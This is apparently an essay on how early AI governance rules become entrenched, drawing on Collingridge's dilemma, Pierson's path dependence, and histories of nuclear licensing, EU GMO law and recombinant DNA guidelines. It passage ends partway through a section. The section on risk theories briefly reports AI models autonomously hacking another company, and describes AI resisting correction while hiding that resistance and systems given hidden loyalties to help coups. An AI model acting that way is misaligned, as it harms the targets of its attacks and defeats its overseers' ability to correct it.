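# Avoiding Premature Entrenchment of Early AI Governance Regimes

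## What is premature entrenchment in AI governance?

An early version of New York's RAISE Act, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, set a separate cost threshold for "distilled" models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, legislators probably had one cheap model in mind, DeepSeek-R1 of January 2025, and dropped the clause from the final text, probably because they saw that an equally dangerous small model built another way could escape it.

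New York could fix this easily because the text was not yet final. Premature entrenchment happens when people write a rule while they still understand the technology poorly, and the rule becomes hard to change before anyone has found out whether it was right. This is an old worry in the study of technology, and it applies with some force to AI because governments are writing the first statutes, setting up the first agencies and discussing the first treaties for a technology whose abilities change noticeably within a year. Making every rule easy to change would not solve the problem, since companies and states have little reason to spend money obeying a rule they expect to disappear.

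### The regimes of late 2026

A regime is a set of rules and the bodies that make, apply and enforce them. The main AI regimes differ a good deal in legal force.

- The EU AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in 2026, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from nine banned practices (which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists) down to uses it leaves alone, and adds separate duties for general-purpose models.
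- California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time as each law defines them, which oblige large developers to publish safety frameworks; Illinois alone also requires an independent audit, as Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, notes.
- The US federal government has no frontier AI statute and acts through the executive: a December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and a June 2026 order invites companies to give the government access to models before release.
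- China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services open to the public to uphold "core socialist values".
- Between states there are mostly proposals, which Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI governance*, groups into bilateral agreements, multilateral agreements and new international institutions, alongside voluntary promises such as the safety commitments that leading AI companies signed in Seoul in May 2024.

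All of these regimes are recent, and parts of them have hardly begun. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026), a US policy group. The EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, do not apply yet. They rely on technical standards that the Commission requested in May 2023 and expected by April 2025. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which its researchers keep up to date, reports that the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one, and published the first standard only in October 2026. Partly because of these delays, EU legislators postponed the start of the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. A large and elaborate law has thus proved fairly easy to amend, at least in its dates, though the amendment left its four levels of risk unchanged.

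### Entrenchment, path dependence and lock-in

A rule or institution is entrenched when it has become much harder to change than it was to create. A statute that took two years of bargaining to pass and would take another two to repeal is durable but not entrenched.

Path dependence is the broader idea that earlier choices limit or steer later ones, and it can occur without entrenchment. For example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model, at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS finds that its threshold remains the reference point for most state bills and that EU negotiators also used it as a benchmark. California and New York both use 10^26. Their legislatures started from the existing figure, although the order does not bind them and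 they could change the number at any time.

Lock-in is the extreme case of entrenchment. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought, 2023) defines a feature of humanity's long-term future as locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about how it would turn out before that time, but afterwards there is much less uncertainty and far fewer outcomes are still at all likely. Its plainest example is human extinction. Another is a future in which independent groups set off to settle space in different directions, making global coordination permanently impossible.

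The uncertainty in this definition is that of a hypothetical, extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. Lock-in could therefore happen while the people involved still think the matter is open. The definition also allows for partial stability, where an institution might withstand everything except the decisions of certain people. An ordinary statute is a mild example, since a majority in the legislature can change it but companies and agencies cannot. No AI law of 2026 looks locked in by this standard. The three authors are concerned with institutions that are run by artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work as well as people can), and that might keep fixed goals for millions of years.

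Ordinary entrenchment does damage on a smaller scale by destroying option value, which is the value of being able to choose later, when one knows more. Suppose a legislature has to choose between two rules. It thinks the first is 60 percent likely to be right, and it expects evidence to settle the question in three years. From then on, the right rule will be worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. If the legislature adopts the first rule and can never change it, the expected value is 0.6 × 100 = 60. If it can switch when the evidence arrives, but loses 20 by switching, the expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (100 − 20) = 92.

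The difference of 32 is the option value, which equals the chance of being wrong multiplied by the net gain from switching. Entrenchment is a rise in the cost of switching, and as that cost goes from 20 towards 100, the option value falls to zero. Flexibility is worth at most 32 here, so if companies take a revisable rule so lightly that it loses more than 32 of its value, the legislature is better off binding itself.

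### Collingridge's dilemma

Technology policy researcher David Collingridge gave the classic statement of the underlying difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know the harms are coming and be able to change the technology. They seldom have that knowledge and that ability at the same time. Early on, they can change the technology but know too little to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

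Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but impossible to foresee the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. By the time the damage was clear, changing course had become very hard. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on because the technology is still changing, and its effects appear only once people use it widely and build social and economic life around it. Control also becomes harder as technologies come to depend on one another, because changing one then means changing many.

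Much of the literature discusses only the dilemma, and Genus and Stirling complain that it neglects Collingridge's proposed response. He recommended making decisions that are easy to correct rather than relying on better forecasting, which he thought hopeless. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake costs little, and they can soon undo it. He also advised keeping several technical options open, choosing systems that still work tolerably after an error, and managing entrenchment directly.

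Ease of correction costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and the philosopher Marvin Croy (1996) objects in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that nobody can tell how much to spend on it in the early days of a technology. If no one in 1908 could foresee smog, no one could have priced smog monitoring either. Future mistakes might be trivial, or the problem at hand might be so pressing that a less flexible course is reasonable. I think this is the best argument in the older literature against flexibility as a general rule, though it weakens Collingridge's position less than it first seems to.

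Croy concludes that we learn about a technology gradually, and that while we know very little, it is sensible to try varied approaches and make sure some of them are easy to correct. AI regulation is less varied than the number of jurisdictions suggests. CSIS finds the same four duties recurring in American and European rules: write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks, and reduce them. It attributes the similarity more to the same people being involved in both than to Europe exporting its model. For instance, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and soon afterwards chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. If one of these regimes contains an early mistake, the others probably contain it too.

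Collingridge was writing about technologies, but a similar dilemma applies to the rules that govern them. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, describe statutes as "sticky" because companies arrange their business around a new law, and complying with it creates groups with an interest in keeping it. A legislature that regulates a technology early therefore knows too little to control it well, and by the time it knows more, the rule may itself be hard to change.

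### The pacing problem

A second difficulty is the pacing problem, which Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as one where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". The writer Larry Downes attributes the gap to technology improving exponentially while law and society change in small steps, a version that the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2018) prefers. The gap leaves some activities under obsolete rules and others without any rules.

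Premature entrenchment is different from the pacing problem, though people often confuse the two. A faster legislature would solve only the pacing problem, because legislators would still not know what rules to write. Speed could even make entrenchment worse if it led to more rules based on early guesses.

Those who accept the pacing problem, that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track, disagree about what to do. Dickinson and Frazier think lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting too soon than too late, and would leave most AI harms to the courts, which can extend existing doctrines on defamation or defective products case by case. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) starts from the same premise but concludes that lawmakers should begin with mandatory transparency. The case for waiting is weaker than Dickinson and Frazier make it sound. They describe well how a bad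 statute becomes hard to change, but the second half of Collingridge's dilemma applies to the technology too. While lawmakers wait, companies and customers build around existing AI products, which makes later control expensive. Courts help when a harm has an identifiable victim and a defendant able to pay, but they are poorly suited to harms too large for any later judgment to repair.

### When durability is premature

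Entrenchment is premature when a rule becomes hard to change before people have resolved the uncertainty it rests on. Judging a particular rule therefore means comparing when the evidence is likely to arrive with when the rule is likely to become difficult to change. Neither date can be set precisely. Some questions about AI may never get a final answer, and a government that waited for one would never act. A rule's entrenchment is therefore more or less premature depending on how much its authors still had to learn.

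A rule can last a long time without being a problem. The EU's ninth banned practice covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. No new model is likely to show that the ban was a mistake, and little would be lost if it lasted for a century. A training threshold of 10^26 operations is different because it rests on a guess about how computation relates to danger. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly argue that very stable institutions could be an existential risk if their values were badly chosen and too rigid, but that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run.

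Evidence about AI risk is still arriving quickly enough to change governments' minds. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The Trump administration, which had opposed AI regulation for more than a year, then considered for the first time having the government review models before release, and in June it settled on voluntary review. A regime that had permanently fixed its list of dangers in 2025 would have done so without this evidence.

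### What a regime can freeze

Such a list expresses a theory of what makes AI dangerous, to whom and how. American state laws focus on catastrophes, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and loss of control over the model. The EU's code of practice adds harms to society such as large-scale manipulation. An entrenched regime would keep inspecting for the dangers on its list and requiring reports about them, even if the worst harm came from something else.

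A technical definition can become entrenched separately from the theory behind it. The EU applies its heaviest duties for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Dickinson and Frazier expect many more models to pass such thresholds than legislators intended, and doubt that computation is a reliable sign of danger.

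A regime may also entrench incumbents, the companies already established in the market when a rule takes effect. CSIS observes that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror existing industry practice, and that largely the same few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, advised on all the frameworks. This is weak evidence that the laws protect incumbents, and California's law places its direct burden on the largest firms by exempting developers with annual revenue below $500 million.

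Ideology is an unusual case because the uncertainty is only partly factual. No experiment will settle whether a chatbot should uphold core socialist values, or any other government's values. By entrenching one answer, a society can lose the chance to change its mind. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the extreme form global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than they might have come to hold before.

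## How do early rules become hard to change?

A legislature can usually repeal a law with the same majority that passed it, so if repeal has become harder than passage was, something must have changed in between. Political scientists and lawyers have described several ways this can happen, most of which don't require anyone to act in bad faith. The histories of early rules for nuclear power, genetically modified crops and recombinant DNA give some idea of which explanations are convincing.

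### Increasing returns and compliance costs

The general theory comes from *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* by the political scientist Pierson (2000). He uses "path dependence" narrowly, to mean a process in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely. He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The chance of drawing red is 1/2 at first, 2/3 if the first ball is red, and 3/4 if the second is red too. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, one more draw changes the share of red by less than a percentage point. The share settles, but nobody can predict at what level, because it depends mostly on the first few draws.

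Pierson takes four causes of self-reinforcing processes from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied competing technologies. All four apply to a law that requires AI developers to write and follow safety frameworks. Companies pay set-up costs when they hire staff and build tests. The staff get better at the work, so each year of compliance is cheaper than the last. Customers, insurers and auditors begin to ask for the same documents, so it is convenient for everyone to use one format. Finally, companies that expect the law to stay prepare for it, which makes it more likely to stay.

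Money a company has spent complying with a rule affects its next decision, because what it bought still works under the old rule and may be useless under a new one. People often describe this as a problem of sunk costs, a term Pierson dislikes. To an economist, a sunk cost is money already gone that should not affect the next decision. Suppose two rules protect the public equally well, and each costs a company $10 million to set up for. After that, the first costs $2 million a year and the second $1 million. A company that has spent nothing yet will prefer the second rule, but one already set up for the first would have to spend $10 million to save $1 million a year, which takes ten years to pay off. If it also expects AI to change so much that the second rule will need replacing in five years, it has good reason to oppose the switch. Fast technical change can therefore make companies less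 willing to see a rule updated.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that path dependence does much harm. They argue that it is unfair to call an outcome inefficient if people chose as well as they could with what they knew. If people could have known that another option was better, investors would have made money by backing it. Pierson accepts some of this for markets but thinks it fails for politics, where nobody can patent a better statute or buy shares in it. The burdens of a reform also come now, while the benefits come when somebody else is in office. David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" when an adviser asked him to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security.

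The other half of the objection is stronger. Pierson concedes that knowing about path dependence may not help policymakers who cannot tell in advance which path is the bad one. But a legislature can make its AI rules easier to replace without knowing which of them are mistaken.

### The groups that form around a rule

Rules also affect who organises. People who earn a living from a rule, or whose business already complies with it, have a reason to hire lobbyists and learn how amendments work. Those who would gain from a different rule are often scattered, and some of them would run companies that do not exist yet. Once somebody has paid to start an organisation, it tends to last. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled about 1 percent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least five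 decades.

Dickinson and Frazier mention a case in which an industry that depended on a rule did real damage, though they use it to make a point about large states setting rules for small ones. California's 1975 flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, and manufacturers across the country filled their sofas with flame retardants whose harm to health people understood only later. By the time doctors and firefighters asked for a change, the makers of the chemicals had a market that depended on the rule, and they campaigned hard to keep the rule in place. In 2013, California dropped the test that had made the chemicals necessary.

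Few groups so far have an interest in preserving AI laws. Illinois's audit requirement will support firms that depend on audits for their income, and large developers may come to favor rules they have already paid to meet. But the group of audit firms is still small and the developers are still complaining about the rules, which is one reason to think the rules are easier to change now than they will be in ten years.

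### Veto players

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Some veto players are institutions, such as a president or a second chamber, and others are parties in a coalition. Change becomes harder as their number grows, as their preferences move apart, and as each becomes more united internally.

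Veto players, the bodies that must agree before a law can change, make a law durable but do not entrench it by themselves, because they also had to agree to pass it. A law can become entrenched if they later disagree about how to change it, or if more of them are added. After an accident or a scandal, politicians who normally disagree may all prefer some rule to none and pass one quickly. If, five years later, one side wants it stricter and the other wants it weaker, each can block the other's amendment, and the rule survives even if hardly anyone would choose it. A rule can also start with few veto players and gain more, for example when a legislature copies an agency's guidelines into a statute.

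Some politicians create obstacles to change on purpose. Pierson draws on Terry Moe's work on how American parties design agencies. Parties that expect to lose power may, in Moe's words, "purposely create structures that even they cannot control" to protect agencies from political opponents. Giving up control can also be beneficial. If a king hands control of taxation to a parliament, merchants can invest without fearing that he will seize the proceeds.

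### An agency's expertise and mission

*Foundations for the Future* (2021) argues that early choices about AI institutions matter because new institutions are hard to change and they limit or assist later forms of governance. Institutions are hard to change partly because of what their staff know. An agency hires specialists in the technology of its day, who write guidance and develop review methods for it. They get faster at reviewing familiar products, so applicants submit more of those. The staff then learn still more about familiar products and remain slow with everything else.

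An agency's mission can also make its early rules hard to change. If its only job is to prevent accidents, the public will blame it for every accident but rarely for keeping a useful product off the market, so its officials have little reason to relax a requirement that is no longer needed. Pierson adds that people working in complicated settings tend to absorb information that fits their existing picture and filter out the rest. Agencies seldom have competitors, so they rarely face the financial losses that a firm suffers when its picture is wrong.

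Expert staff can also help change a rule, because they are the most likely to notice that it no longer makes sense and the only ones who can write a replacement.

### Technical standards and legal categories

Laws on technical subjects usually leave the details to standards. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the law they cover. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method is good enough. Most companies will follow the standards, auditors will train on them, and software vendors will build products for them. Changing a standard then means retraining the auditors and rewriting the software, even if the statute allows the change.

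Standards can become hard to change even without legal force. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary generative-AI profile in 2024, and *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) describes it as the benchmark people now use in practice to grade AI risk management. Governments can sometimes replace an entrenched standard by making everyone switch at once, as Britain did when it adopted the metric system. Pierson considers that an easy case because the switch was cheap and mainly required people to act at the same time.

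Legal categories spread differently. One law defines a term, and later laws either copy the wording or refer to the original. Copied definitions are easier to change. California and New York share a compute threshold, but each can change its own without consulting the other. If ten laws refer to a single definition, amending it changes all ten, and everyone affected by any of them has a reason to get involved. Legislators who want a small change find it easier to leave the definition alone and add an exception. This is one way prescriptive mandates can end up "freezing early assumptions into law", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as an especially serious danger for emerging technologies.

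### Nuclear licensing in the United States

The Atomic Energy Commission issued the basic American rules for licensing reactors, known as Part 50, in 1956. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), added a second procedure, Part 52, in 1989. The NRC (2026) acknowledges that Part 50 developed around light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core. Much of this happened gradually; in the early 1970s, for instance, regulators added design criteria for water-cooled plants and detailed requirements for emergency cooling. A company whose reactor used molten salt or helium as a coolant had to request exemptions from rules about equipment its reactor did not have.

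In 2019, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write rules for any type of reactor. The NRC proposed them in October 2024 and approved them on 25 March 2026, almost two years before the deadline. The new rules, called Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). They came 70 years after Part 50, which remains in force. Part 53 is an optional licensing route alongside the two older ones, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

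Probably nobody had a licence under it by early November. Saltfoss, a Danish company that designs floating molten-salt power plants, said then that it expected to be the first advanced reactor developer to get one (World Nuclear News, *Saltfoss targets US licensing for floating power plant*, 2026). It did not intend to send the NRC even its plan for engaging with the regulator until early 2027.

The older rules are now changing quickly too. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to undertake a "wholesale revision" of its regulations (quoted in K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reported a 553-page proposal in July 2026. In September, gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) described changes that would apply to existing plants as well as new ones. In October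 the NRC issued a rule that lets applicants rely on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the Energy and War Departments. That rule amended Part 53 about six months after Part 53 took effect.

So much change in eighteen months suggests that veto players were not the main obstacle. The NRC could rewrite its regulations without a vote in Congress, and for decades nobody with enough influence pressed it to. Utilities that already ran light-water reactors had little to gain from rules for other designs. The NRC's expertise and mission probably mattered too. In the 2024 ADVANCE Act, Congress made the agency rewrite its mission statement so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In November 2026 the NRC narrowed the work of its expert safety committee to "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies and other important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's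 *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Congress created that committee in the Atomic Energy Act, so the NRC can reduce its role by regulation but cannot abolish it.

In the American Nuclear Society's report *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh presents these changes as removing friction left over from the 1960s and 1970s, when regulators knew less and had weaker tools for analysing safety. He may be right about many of the rules. But a regulator under orders to go faster could also discard some useful ones, and it will take years of operating experience to find out whether it did.

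The old rules are a weak explanation for why the United States nearly stopped building reactors. American utilities began cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast and construction and borrowing had become expensive. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 strengthened public opposition. Utilities complained a good deal about regulation, but often because requirements changed during construction, which is close to the opposite of entrenchment. More recently, the two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were light-water designs, as the rules assumed, but they still started up about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than twice the original estimate of about $14 billion.

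Licensing rules partly explain which reactors Americans built, but light-water reactors already had a head start. The US Navy chose them for submarines, and the first civilian plants benefited from that work. Pierson lists the light-water reactor among the standard examples of increasing returns in technology, but notes that critics dispute whether better technologies really lost in many of these cases. Regulators then developed licensing rules around the light-water reactor, which was already ahead. The rules made other designs slower and more expensive to approve, but did not exclude them. A helium-cooled reactor ran in Colorado from 1979 to 1989, and in 2023 the NRC allowed Kairos Power to build a test reactor cooled by molten salt.

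### Genetically modified organisms in the EU

In Europe, the trouble came from the legal definition of a genetically modified organism (GMO). Directive 2001/18, which the EU adopted in March 2001 to replace a similar 1990 law, defines GMOs by how they are made, as organisms whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Anyone who wants to sell a GMO needs a risk assessment and an authorisation. The directive exempts plants produced by mutagenesis, the deliberate creation of mutations, because breeders had long used radiation and chemicals for that purpose without apparent harm.

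Gene editing with CRISPR, like radiation, produces mutations, but at a chosen place in the genome. A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, went to court over whether the mutagenesis exemption in the EU's 2001 GMO directive covered newer techniques like this. On 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covers only mutagenesis techniques with a long safety record, so plants made with newer ones fall under the full rules. A plant with thousands of random mutations from radiation could go to market without a GMO authorisation, while a plant with one small edit could not, even if both carried the same useful change. The court had a reasonable argument from the directive's text and its emphasis on precaution, but the legislators who wrote the directive could not have considered CRISPR gene editing, which scientists developed in 2012.

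Correcting this took a long time. The European Commission found in 2021 that the law was not fit for some new techniques, and it proposed a replacement in 2023. The Council, where national governments vote, concluded the negotiations on 21 April 2026, and the European Parliament approved the text on 17 June. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026) came into force on 16 July, but most of it will not apply until 17 July 2028, ten years after the ruling.

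Under the new system, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary, *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026), plants with a limited number of changes that could have come from conventional breeding are classed as NGT-1 and, once verified, treated much like ordinary plants. Plants with larger or more complex changes, called NGT-2, stay under the GMO rules. The law makes some obvious concessions. Organic farmers may not use either class, bags of NGT-1 seed must carry a label, and no plant engineered to tolerate herbicides can count as NGT-1. Parliament voted in 2024 to ban patents on all these plants, then settled for disclosure and voluntary licensing. A late attempt to restore most of the ban failed because amendments at that stage needed an absolute majority.

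The 2001 legal definition of a GMO has survived all of this unamended. Inf’OGM, a French watchdog group that opposes the reform, points out that the edited plants still meet it. The new regulation adds a special regime for them. The EU's 2003 regulation on genetically modified food and feed also relies on the 2001 definition, so changing it would have reopened much more than the question of gene editing.

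England is a useful comparison because it inherited the same EU rules and then left the EU. In a Westminster system, one party usually controls both the government and the legislature, which leaves a single veto player. Parliament passed an act on precision breeding in 2023, and detailed regulations followed in 2025, about three years before the EU's rules will apply. That gap is smaller than the difference in the number of veto players would suggest, and some of it must reflect the government's eagerness to show a benefit from leaving the EU. The English reform is not secure either. Osborne Clarke reports that the High Court has allowed a challenge over the decision not to require labels.

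Public opposition is the main rival explanation, and for older GMOs it is probably the better one. Between 1998 and 2004, European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops even though the law provided a procedure for doing so. Consumers distrusted the products, supermarkets removed them, and ministers had little to gain by voting for approval. A different legal definition of a GMO would not have changed that, but it would have kept many gene-edited plants out of the dispute. The rules therefore explain why Europe treated gene editing like older genetic modification, and opposition explains much of why this had such serious consequences. The two are hard to separate completely, because a legal category and a compulsory label also give campaigners something to organise around.

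### Recombinant DNA

In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Scientists themselves had asked for restrictions, first through a voluntary pause in 1974 and then at the Asilomar conference in California in 1975. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities. For riskier work, researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory.

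The NIH relaxed these guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and again several times in the following years. By the early 1980s most of the experiments they had originally restricted were exempt or needed only minimal precautions.

The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA were easy to change, mostly for the reverse of the reasons that nuclear and GMO rules were hard to change. They were conditions on research grants, so the NIH director could revise them after consulting an advisory committee and the public, without asking Congress. They kept this flexibility partly by luck, since members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, including one that would have created a separate regulatory commission, but passed none of them. The guidelines also graded experiments by level, so officials could move one type of experiment down a level without changing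 the rest. Few people had much reason to defend the strict version, because it had not created an industry of auditors or suppliers, and the scientists who bore the burden of it wanted it relaxed.

Evidence also arrived quickly. Specialists on gut bacteria concluded at a 1977 workshop that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Researchers then put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The results, published in 1979, suggested that the danger was small.

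The NIH guidelines are the best historical example of an early rule that stayed open to revision, but people should be careful about how much they infer from them. The evidence was reassuring, and nearly every organised interest, including the first biotechnology companies, wanted looser rules. Nobody learned whether the NIH could have tightened the guidelines as easily if the mice had fallen ill. Critics also objected at the time that the scientists under the rules had too much say in writing them. AI companies would presumably welcome an easy way to relax their obligations too, but governments might need to tighten them.

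The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA suggest that a rule can be easy to revise and still be binding. Universities followed them because the NIH could withdraw their funding. In 1981 it cut grants to Martin Cline, a UCLA researcher who had put recombinant DNA into patients without approval. Private companies took no NIH money and so did not have to follow the guidelines, although many said they complied voluntarily.

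### The California report's case for acting early

Path dependence can also be an argument for making rules sooner. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three senior academics and policy experts for advice on AI. Their group responded with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). One of its eight principles is that early design choices are critical because they shape what technology and policy can do later. The report takes no position on any particular bill.

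Its main example is the internet. The US Department of Defense developed the early network for a small community whose members trusted one another, and its designers gave little attention to security. Researchers were warning about this by the 1970s, and one 1976 article counted 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but nobody fixed the underlying weaknesses, and by 2002 the network had so many commercial users and providers that the flaws were effectively locked in. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely".

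The history supports the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, that control gets harder with time, but it is weaker support for early regulation. The Defense Department was building the network and could have changed its design directly, while California can only regulate companies that build AI. The authors acknowledge some differences, including that developers can test AI models in isolation and have more control over their release. They do not show that legislators in the 1980s would have chosen good security requirements, and a bad requirement might have lasted as long as the flaws did. Their figures for the damage are also hard to reconcile, since they put the annual cost to the United States at millions of dollars but consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions.

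I find the tobacco example from Bommasani and colleagues more useful, because there an early rule existed but was too weak. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required one line on cigarette packets warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for that line over stronger wording. Weaker federal rules then displaced tougher state efforts, they write, an effect lawyers call preemption. A mild rule can therefore last too long, especially if it prevents anyone else from passing a stricter one, though critics of early AI laws mostly worry about strict rules lasting too long.

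For AI, the group recommends thresholds that governments can adapt over time, both by adjusting the number and by replacing the measure itself. Three months after the report appeared, California's legislature passed its frontier AI law using the threshold from President Biden's revoked order.

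## What happens when a regime rests on one theory of AI risk?

California's frontier AI law sets a compute threshold and also defines catastrophic risk, and members of Congress have since put nearly the same definition into a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Such definitions get less attention than thresholds, but they determine what companies have to test for, what auditors check and when officials may step in. Each one reflects a theory of what makes AI dangerous. At least five theories have serious supporters, and a policy that supporters of one theory see as protection can be the very thing that supporters of another consider dangerous.

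### Five theories of risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky did much to develop the theory that people could lose control of AI systems. Developers cannot yet specify a system's goals exactly or check what it has learned to pursue. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and hard to reach once the system is switched off, so a capable system with slightly wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction and hide its resistance. In 2026 OpenAI models hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on their own, without OpenAI intending it, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The incident is good evidence that models can attack a company with nobody directing them, but much weaker evidence that they would try to take over.

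People who worry about misuse expect trouble from models that do exactly what the user asks. Making a dangerous pathogen, or finding a flaw in well-tested software, used to take years of training, and few people with that training wanted to kill strangers. If a model supplies the skill, many more of the people who do want to could try. One attacker may be enough, so on this theory the number of people with access matters a great deal.

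Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar also worry about obedient AI systems in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing a country has so far needed many helpers, and soldiers and officials have often stopped coups by refusing to take part. AI systems could do the helpers' work. The paper describes the danger as greatest when systems are loyal to one leader, when somebody has built hidden loyalties into them, or when a small group, such as a government or a company's executives, has far better AI than everyone else.

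In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose their influence without a coup or a rogue system, even if AI improves only in small steps. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes and labour, and companies listen to people because they need workers and customers. As AI takes over more of the work, both have less reason to listen. Good intentions offer little protection, because a company that keeps human managers on principle may lose to one that does not. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a real weakness, since the decline might take decades and a war or a public backlash could stop it.

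The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy because factories had to reorganise around it. They distinguish what a model can do from how quickly people put it to use, and argue that slow adoption leaves time to respond. Their claim is about adoption, so the rapid improvement of models since 2025 does not refute it. It is less reassuring about harms that do not depend on adoption, such as one company's model breaking into another company's systems.

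| Theory | What its supporters want | Harm that tends to get little attention |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Tests before use, containment, limits on the pace of development or, in one proposal, a treaty against premature superintelligence | Harm from systems that obey the wrong people |
| Misuse | Restricted access, safeguards against dangerous requests, guarded model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Abuse by whoever still has access |
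| Concentration of power | AI that refuses illegal orders, checks for hidden loyalties, access for several institutions | Attacks and accidents once more people hold powerful models |
| Gradual disempowerment | Data on human influence, international coordination, rules on how far institutions may rely on AI | Sudden disasters, and abuse of the authority needed to slow adoption |
| Normal technology | Better defences, rules for particular uses, wide availability | A catastrophe too fast for institutions to adapt |

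Many researchers believe more than one of these theories. Finnveden, for example, also co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, which covers risks from misaligned AI as well as from human rulers. A statute can't accommodate several theories as easily, because its drafters have to specify which harms count.

### Where the remedies conflict

A government could not adopt every measure in the table, because some of them undo others. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) compares two conflicting proposals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects national security concerns to force the US government to bar private companies from the most advanced work and run a single project itself. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, wants to avoid such closed and centralised development, and would put effort into technologies that favour defenders.

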